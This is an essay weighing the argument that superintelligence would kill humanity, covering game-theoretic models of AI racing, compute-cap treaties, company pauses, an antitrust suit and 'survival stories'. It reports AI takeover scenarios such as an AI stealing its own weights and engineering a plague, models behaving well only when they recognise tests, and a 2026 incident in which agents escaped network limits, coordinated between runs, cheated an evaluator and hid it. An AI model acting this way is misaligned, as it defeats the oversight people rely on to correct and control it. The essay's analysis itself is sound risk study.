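Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would do better to trade with humans than to kill them. According to the law of comparative advantage, a country that is better at producing everything still gains by trading with a less productive one. MIRI replies that this fails when one side can gain more by taking what the other has. People used to keep horses for work, but once they had cars, they had little reason to go on "trading" with horses and sent many to be made into glue. This is a good reply, since the law doesn't guarantee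 that the less productive side will earn enough to live on.

The premise is weaker if the system's goals are limited. A system whose only goal was to finish today's work would have little use for most of the planet's resources. MIRI would say that companies will instead build systems that persistently pursue long-term goals, because those are more useful. That forecast is plausible, but people could influence what companies build, for example by restricting how long AI agents work without supervision.

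A superintelligence might also care about people slightly, and that might be enough, because keeping eight billion people alive would use a tiny share of the resources it could reach. According to the book's supplement, most ways of caring about humans would still turn out badly, because "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". Mink, for example, cared in a sense about conversations with humans and put them in cages, but those people were still alive. The argument gives better support to the claim that humanity would lose control than to the claim that everyone would die, and Christiano's estimates show a similar gap.

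### Whether a superintelligence would win

MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans and never rest. Each would do nearly two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI expects humanity to fare in a war against this nation as an eleventh-century army would against a modern one. It concedes that the scientists couldn't invent things 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time. But it thinks they would plan carefully, need fewer tests and prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which work and multiply quickly.

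The book illustrates the premise with a story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals a copy of its own weights, runs the copy where nobody is watching, and spreads an infection that seems mild but later gives people cancer. People desperate for cures give it more and more computing power.

Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that each step of the story suggests a precaution. AI companies could guard their models' weights better. Laboratories that make biological materials could check who is ordering them. Cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful system writes and look for signs of a plot. Kraus also finds it hard to believe that, in a world with AI that advanced, Sable's developers would do hardly any safety testing and no government would ever suspect that an AI caused the plague. By then there might also be billions of other capable AI agents, and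 some could help stop a hostile one.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI agents to side with each other against humans if nobody knows how to give any of them the right goals. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would behave well until it was sure of winning, and that it could prepare many plans at once and need only one to succeed. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the barriers expected to contain a dangerous AI may already be gone. Around 2005, sceptics said that nobody would be stupid enough to connect such an AI to the internet or let it run a factory. Companies now routinely connect AI to the internet, and Alexander expects investors to compete to build automated factories for it.

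Checkpoints would work best against a system only somewhat more capable than people, which would have to steal weights, order materials and recruit helpers without making a mistake. They would offer much less protection against a system that far exceeds the best humans at finding weaknesses, especially if people had come to depend on it. The International AI Safety Report's reassuring judgement about today's systems isn't evidence about superintelligence. If someone did build a superintelligence with hostile goals, humanity would probably lose. It is more useful to ask whether weaker hostile systems would fail first, early enough for people to learn from them.

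### Only one attempt

Engineers usually make things safe by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this won't work for superintelligence because there is a gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone, so people can test and correct it. After, it could kill everyone if it tried, so the developers' methods have to work the first time. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and can't recall when something breaks. They also compare it to nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run away faster than operators can respond, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent searches for mistakes.

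Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AI that is easy to switch off and AI that could take over the world. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, and they expect AI to spend time at similar levels of power. During that time, people could notice failures and correct them. They say this has already worked, since language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as developers found problems and fixed them.

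Yudkowsky and Soares compare developing AI gradually to enslaving young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, one day they will be big enough to "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons behave. Yudkowsky and Soares are still right that slow growth helps only if tests on a weak system are evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. A system that understood its situation might behave well during tests whatever its goals.

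A recent finding shows how this could mislead developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a new training method had greatly reduced covert rule-breaking by models in tests. But the models had also become more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which might explain some of the improvement. So far, developers have caught many such failures while the systems were still too weak to do great harm, which supports Barnett and colleagues. Such failures may become harder to catch, though, if models get better at recognising tests.

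Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. A surgeon's first operation on a living patient is also a first critical try, but it comes after years of watching, practising and assisting.

AI might also help researchers. Kraus thinks this may be the best reason for optimism, because AI systems too weak to take over could speed up research on aligning their successors. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans couldn't tell which of its proposed solutions were correct. The second objection is more serious, because although checking a solution is often easier than finding one, that may not be true here if the only real test is to build a superintelligence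 and see what happens.

How useful any of this is depends on how quickly AI passes from harmless to overwhelming. Sable becomes dangerous when an imaginary new technique makes it much cleverer overnight. Alexander complains that this assumption produces the future the authors predict, and that they should have spent more time defending it. When MIRI posted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, one reader guessed that a three-year period with nearly human-level AI would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third.

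Responding to *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher Will MacAskill estimated that once AI fully automates AI research, it will produce three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He gave a 10–20% chance that progress would be much faster. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that self-improving AI might be close, which makes the possibility of much faster progress more pressing but doesn't show how fast the improvement would be.

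### Near-certainty or a substantial risk

MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The first premise is nearly certain, so the estimate depends on the other four. It is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises being true. To reach 90%, the four have to average about 97%.

| Probability given to each of the four disputed premises | Chance that all four hold |
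|---|---|
| 97.4% | 90% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% |

Yudkowsky has long warned, fairly, that people can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into steps, because they forget that later steps become more likely if the early ones are true and that the same outcome can come about in other ways. An AI that could hide its goals from its developers would probably also be good at winning a conflict, so someone who accepts the second premise should give a high probability to the fourth. But 97% is a lot of confidence to place in the claims that training will fail and that no earlier failure will teach people enough to prevent the last one. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and the evidence from existing models is mixed.

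Most reviewers who take the danger seriously do not fully accept the claim in the book's title. In his *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with it after adding "probably" before "dies". Alexander puts his p(doom) below 25%. MacAskill calls the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" and suggests a range of 1–40%. He accepts that present alignment work may be insufficient, but asks how anyone can be confident enough that it will fall short, even with help from AI and extra time, to conclude that only a worldwide halt would make a difference.

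The evidence supports a substantial risk, neither negligible nor nearly certain. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand would have to be very sure that at least one of the premises is false, and the best objections to most of them show only that they might be. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten about people who reassure themselves by multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps. He finds it hard to do this honestly and get below a 5–10% chance of the worst case within ten years. A reader replying to MacAskill reversed his question and asked how anyone could be confident that the work will be sufficient.

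## The argument that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built

Even if superintelligence would kill everyone, humanity could survive by never building it. Anyone who thinks extinction is inevitable must therefore also argue that somebody will build it whatever other people do. People who argue this usually say that the rewards in money and military power are too great to refuse, that rivals will carry on if one company or country stops, and that an agreement to stop would fail because nobody could verify that the others were keeping it.

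People who disagree about much else have accepted this argument. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He thought that if the most powerful developers all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere on Earth. Early in 2026, Amodei argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. By September, he was proposing international limits on the pace of AI progress.

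### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Simultaneous inventions are good evidence for it. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so if either had given up, telephones would still have arrived at about the same time.

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is a careful version of this argument. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture includes no date, so a person could accept it and still expect a treaty to hold off superintelligence for a century. Bostrom also describes a cruder version. When a policymaker proposes cutting funds for a risky field, scientists reply that somebody,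 somewhere, will do the research anyway. Grace thinks Bostrom rejects the cruder version.

Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey of researchers, replies that people pursue very few of the technologies they could. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Other delays were deliberate. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

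Penicillin did eventually arrive, so these cases are better evidence that people can delay a valuable technology than that they can prevent it. But a delay could help a lot. Grace points out that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them has to go into useful work on the problem. Governments and public opinion can also change in that time.

### How a race raises the danger

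*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

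A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

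s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
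|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous because a leading team that sees a rival close behind has to skip precautions to stay ahead. The smaller its lead, the more it has to skip. AI companies publish their models' test scores and follow their rivals' scores closely, so their situation is probably closer to full information than to none.

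The model suggests remedies such as merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time. However, it can't show that the race is unstoppable, because it assumes that somebody always finishes. It doesn't include any option for a team to decide against building AI or for a government to stop it from doing so.

### Whether two rivals could both hold back

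In a simpler example that includes that choice, two countries each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 4. Any race, even by one country alone, has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe, which gives both countries a payoff of −20. The expected payoff from racing alone is therefore 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p, which is 8.5 when p is 5%.

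| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Left behind | How sure of the rival's restraint a country must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 8.5 | 2.8 | −1 | even certainty is not enough |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | −0.8 | −4 | 62% |
| 50% | 6 | −5 | −8 | −10 | 15% |

At 5%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is unstable because either country could raise its payoff from 6 to 8.5 by breaking the agreement.

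This changes when p passes 4/30, or about 13%. Racing alone is then worth less than the 6 a country gets from mutual restraint, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. At 20%, racing gives it −0.8 and holding back gives it −4, and racing remains the better choice at any p below 100%. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the countries end up with depends on what each expects the other to do.

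Agreeing about the danger therefore helps a great deal. When both countries put the risk at 20%, each needs 62% confidence in the other, but when both put it at 50%, each needs only 15%. That confidence still has to come from inspections, a record of keeping promises, or some other assurance. Both governments also have to believe the risk is high, because one that puts it at 5% will race even against a rival it trusts completely.

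In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Trump thinks the fears are overblown, and he told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Leaders have the strongest incentive to race when they see little danger and expect to win.

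The example slightly overstates the appeal of racing because it leaves out any danger that a second racer adds. Suppose the risk is 20% with one country racing and higher with two. If the second country's entry would raise the risk above one third, that country does better to drop out, even though its rival continues. Competition could easily raise the risk that much if it makes both sides neglect safety, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

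Grace's games give similar results. In one, a country that builds AI alone can take everything its rival has, but building it at all carries a 50% chance of destroying both countries. Each country's best choice is to do whatever the other does. In another, two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and each also gets half the benefit of the other's safety work. Even if unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety, the player should put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a rival's win with half the benefit of that work is less dangerous than the player's own win with no precautions. Grace warns that the models are flawed and that small changes in the numbers can reverse the advice, but they still give good reason to doubt that racing is obviously the rational choice.

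Grace also argues that countries might not need an agreement. Everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty, because nobody gains from eating it. If superintelligence would kill whoever built it, spreading good information might be enough to stop people from building it. But people with the same information disagree about the danger. If ten companies could build superintelligence and nine thought it too dangerous, the tenth could still build it. Scott Alexander raised the related worry that campaigns for caution mostly slow down people who were already careful.

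### Technologies that people have held back

Human cloning is a good example of restraint without a binding worldwide treaty. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone since. Grace puts cloning and the genetic modification of humans on her list of technologies that countries have barely pursued, even though she thinks both could make a country more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. The comparison with AI is weak in one important way, because a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit, while an AI company can sell a better model within months.

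Biological weapons had more obvious military uses. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and an international convention banned the weapons in 1972. The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme, which Russia admitted to in 1992. Most countries did not pursue biological weapons, partly because they are hard to control and can infect the side that uses them. But the Soviet case strongly supports the claim that rivals will cheat on an important agreement if nobody can check.

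Rivals found it easier to agree on nuclear tests, which other countries can detect from far away. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes, because they couldn't agree on inspections. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never entered into force, yet in the twenty years after countries began signing it, the only tests detected were by India, Pakistan and North Korea. The 1963 signatories limited a dangerous technology during a bitter rivalry, but the main powers already had working bombs, so the bans limited further development and did not prevent the first bomb from being built.

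In some respects, AI is harder to restrain than any of these technologies. Each improvement is profitable, developers use the same chips for harmless and dangerous work, and a thief can copy a finished model. It is also unclear how far anyone can go before the danger begins. In other respects, AI is easier to restrain. A misaligned superintelligence would threaten even the country that built it, unlike a nuclear bomb, and training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. The historical cases show that people have held back valuable technologies before, but that doesn't mean they would hold back AI.

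Some safety researchers who share Grace's concern about extinction think a slowdown could backfire. They argue that chips would keep improving and piling up during a pause, so the first developer to start again might advance very quickly and have less chance to learn from intermediate systems. Grace concedes that faster progress now could mean smoother progress later, and that researchers may do their most useful safety work on the most advanced systems. She thinks these arguments could go either way. The objection about chips applies mainly to a pause that restricts training but lets companies stockpile chips.

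### What an international halt would involve

Proposals for a worldwide halt usually start with limits on computing power, or "compute". An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons and would impose a moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's more recent draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's AI. The halt would last until development could resume without the risk of catastrophe.

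Monitoring compute is possible because large training runs need so many chips. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, but 79 years on the 100 chips that a developer could hide in an ordinary building.

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Manufacturers could report every sale of advanced AI chips, and owners could be required to keep them in registered data centres. Inspectors could then count the chips and compare the total with production records. Power supplies, satellite images and whistleblowers could help them find unregistered sites. They would also have to check what the chips were doing, since the same hardware can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

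A cap on compute gets weaker as methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, then after four years about 1,200 chips could do the work that once took 100,000. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. It also bans research that would make the agreement harder to verify, which could include ways to train a powerful model on many small, scattered groups of chips. The limits on research are probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

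The claim that nobody could verify an agreement is therefore too strong while frontier training still depends on large data centres. It will become more accurate if small groups of chips are enough to do that training. For now, a more immediate obstacle is that governments lack the political will to make such an agreement, as MIRI admits.

Some company leaders have proposed smaller steps. In an essay of 12 September 2026, as described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranks agreements with rival states by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers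 but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

A speed limit might be easier to negotiate than a halt, because neither side would have to give up the technology. But it would do less to prevent extinction if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that slow progress would also kill everyone unless people used the extra time to solve alignment.

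### When companies hold back

In 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it and no laboratory paused. Each company could say it was more careful than its rivals and that stopping alone would only put one of them ahead.

By the summer of 2026, companies were saying they would like to slow down if others did too. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary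 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and in September he said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called the endorsements "startling". The companies now agreed publicly that restraint would be good, but they still had no way to assure each other that they would practise it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, which could provide some of that assurance.

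By then OpenAI had paused some work on its own. In July its AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were also early signs that an upcoming OpenAI model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller tests.

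OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and expand its monitoring. If the new monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it covered. Anthropic, its main rival, didn't join the pause and said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

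The second pause was wider. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Hours later, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models and expected to "hit pause" again in future, according to Condon. Experimental models had also exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to get around a block on internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

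These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition prevents a company from stopping. OpenAI accepted delays and higher costs while its rivals kept working. But it stopped only for days or weeks, to repair its own security, and always intended to continue. A company that paused for years would lose customers, staff and investors to rivals, who could build superintelligence without it. OpenAI now says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

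### The antitrust lawsuit

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to give each other the assurance they need to slow down. On 18 September 2026, six days after the executives endorsed a slowdown, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs, who want to represent subscribers nationwide, claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (AP, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

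The plaintiffs rely mainly on what the executives said in public on 12 September. They also cite the July statement in which staff acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, but say that agreeing to do it together is an unlawful "shortcut" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't dismiss the danger either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

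Felstead, an antitrust specialist, had described the legal problem in June. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But they usually condemn agreements to limit output whatever the reasons for them, and a joint pause could count as one. Even a court that considered the reasons might reject safety as a defence, as the Supreme Court did when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost could owe three times the damages, and the prospect of years of litigation might deter even a company that expected to win.

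A pause carries more legal risk as it becomes more credible. Companies that each decide to pause under public pressure run little legal risk, but none can count on the others. If they promise to stop together, notify each other of dangerous results, allow inspections and punish anyone who cheats, they can rely on each other much more, but they also create good evidence of an illegal agreement. One compromise is for each company to sign a separate contract with an auditor, who tests the models and tells the companies when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

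Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies could begin those discussions without one. The plaintiffs would have to prove that there was an agreement, and public statements like these may not amount to one. Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their systems reach specified capabilities, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation.

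## The ways humanity could survive, and whether any has been secured

A ban on superintelligence is only one way for humanity to survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument for doom to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If either premise is false, people survive. The three philosophers describe four main ways this could happen, which they call survival stories:

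1. Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
2. Cultural plateau: people ban the research.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: some of these systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues ask how people would survive the next few thousand years. Anyone confident of survival has to rely on at least one story about how it happens, and these stories are speculative. Critics of the argument for doom often make the same objection to a single account of how AI would kill everyone.

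The three use "destruction" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a world where AI governs but leaves people free in their personal lives. Such a world would still count as permanent disempowerment, so the chance of an existential catastrophe is somewhat higher than their figures for destruction.

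### Technical limits

One reason to expect a plateau is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising. It includes abilities such as learning, planning and creativity, and improvements in each may not add up to a mind that surpasses humans overall. Other sceptics think language models will run out of human writing to learn from, or that making them larger will never teach them to plan. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, considered it plausible that shortages of data or energy would slow or halt progress before 2030, but thought progress could also continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

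AI might be dangerous without far exceeding human ability. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of systems, each about as capable as a person, running much of the economy and many weapons. To protect humanity, a plateau in AI progress would have to come before that point and last. Shortages of data or energy give more reason to expect slow progress for a decade than for a millennium.

Progress in 2026 has made this story harder to believe. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, found that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. According to Le Poidevin, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations reported in July 2026 that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take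 a skilled person a day or more, which seems to require planning. Progress could still stop, but nothing so far suggests it will soon.

### A ban

Even if inspectors could verify a ban, governments would still have to want one. Cappelen and colleagues quote Amodei saying in 2024 that there was no emergency, only "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". Amodei and the heads of rival companies have since endorsed a slower pace, so disbelief is now a smaller obstacle.

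Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the most plausible routes to a ban. Airships never recovered from the Hindenburg disaster, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power. But governments haven't banned cars, which kill more than a million people a year, or most sources of air pollution, which kills about seven million. An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI is clearly the cause, and if developers can't prevent a repeat with a small fix. However, very large accidents are less likely to happen, and the largest would kill everyone who could impose a ban.

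The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 shows how hard it is to meet these conditions. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes the attack. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got round network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps.

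Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary legal liability. The panel partly agrees. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) called neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident. OpenAI improved its security and carried on, but poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why they cheated and tried to hide it. Cappelen and colleagues had predicted that people would be tempted to blame an accident on human error or on some feature that developers could correct.

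### Goals that leave people alive

Humanity could survive an AI system that wasn't good, as long as the system had no reason to destroy people. It might care only about pure mathematics, for example, or leave to explore space. Some researchers hope to go further and build systems that predict and explain without goals of their own, then use them to check what less trustworthy agents do.

Companies have little reason to settle for an indifferent AI. Cappelen and colleagues expect that a company whose superintelligence immediately flew off into space would build another that it could use. Useful AI workers would pursue the interests of the companies that employ them, and those interests already conflict with other people's. Instrumental convergence could also turn an AI with harmless final goals against people. Or such an AI might keep people in something like a wildlife refuge, where they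 would survive but have no say over their future.

Developers' methods for shaping goals are also unreliable. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. They call alignment "an open scientific problem". The UN panel's July report found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, according to the news outlet Rudaw. In the Hugging Face incident, agents then disobeyed outside a laboratory experiment. The incident is a reason to doubt that present training methods would prevent a superintelligence from wanting people dead, though it doesn't show that one would.

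### Catching dangerous systems

Oversight could work even if alignment fails. Developers might use lie detectors that read a model's internal activity, or other AI systems that watch its behaviour, and switch the model off if it began planning an attack. People did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight could work for thousands of years. Every safeguard relies somewhere on a fallible person, rule or machine, and small risks accumulate. Suppose a system able to kill everyone tries to do so on 1,000 separate occasions, and oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each time. Humanity's chance of surviving every attempt is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. To raise it to 90%, people would have to cut the failure rate to about 1 in 9,500.

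AI could help improve the safeguards, and might keep them ahead of the danger most of the time. But AI could develop a new ability before anyone had a defence against it. The owner of a perfectly controlled system would also be tempted to give up a little control over it, because doing so might bring them a lot of power.

Oversight has become harder because models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, according to Bengio and colleagues. When developers penalise a model for evading oversight, it may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving as they intended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping the 2026 incident gave no assurance that more capable agents could be controlled. It left open whether today's safeguards would work against agents that can "understand them and plan around them".

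### From the stories to a probability

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails, so the probability of doom is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They give examples of what different people might believe. Each story's percentage is the chance that it succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

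| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Fairly ordinary disagreements about each story can therefore produce enormous disagreements about doom. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, where the optimist's 99.99% is only about three times the pessimist's 34%.)

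Multiplying the four safeguards' individual chances of failure gives the chance that all of them fail only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Someone who judges that each safeguard, considered alone, has a 50% chance of failing could easily overlook this and reach the moderate optimist's 6.25% by mistake.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of four safeguards has a 20% chance of failing if it is slow and an 80% chance if it is fast. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing overall. The chance that all four fail is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or about 21%, which is more than three times the 6% it would be if the failures were independent. Once one safeguard has failed, progress is probably fast, so the chance that the next one will fail rises from 50% to 68%.

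A race between countries could have the same effect. A government that rejects a ban to stay ahead may also hurry its alignment work and accept weak oversight. But some failures could strengthen the next safeguard. If AI doesn't plateau, its growing power may frighten people into banning it. The answers in the table already account for these effects only if the person giving them imagines that each earlier safeguard has failed.

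Cappelen and colleagues use the method to argue that the chance of destruction is probably at least 5%. Someone who puts the chance of a plateau or a ban at 80% leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge. To keep the total risk under 5%, they have to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would then succeed, and keep succeeding for thousands of years. The method leaves out some other ways to survive, such as a lasting standoff between hostile AI systems, and including them would lower the figure. It also can't supply good values for the four probabilities. But anyone who gives a very low p(doom) should be able to say which of the survival stories they are so sure of.

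### Whether the danger is already being handled

Many people see no need for such calculations yet. In September 2026, Axios answered the question of whether AI could cause doomsday with "We're not there yet." It cited the international report by Bengio and colleagues, published in February, which is the most authoritative source for this view. More than 100 experts contributed, with nominees from over 30 countries. They came from more than one side of the debate, as Kapoor was in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

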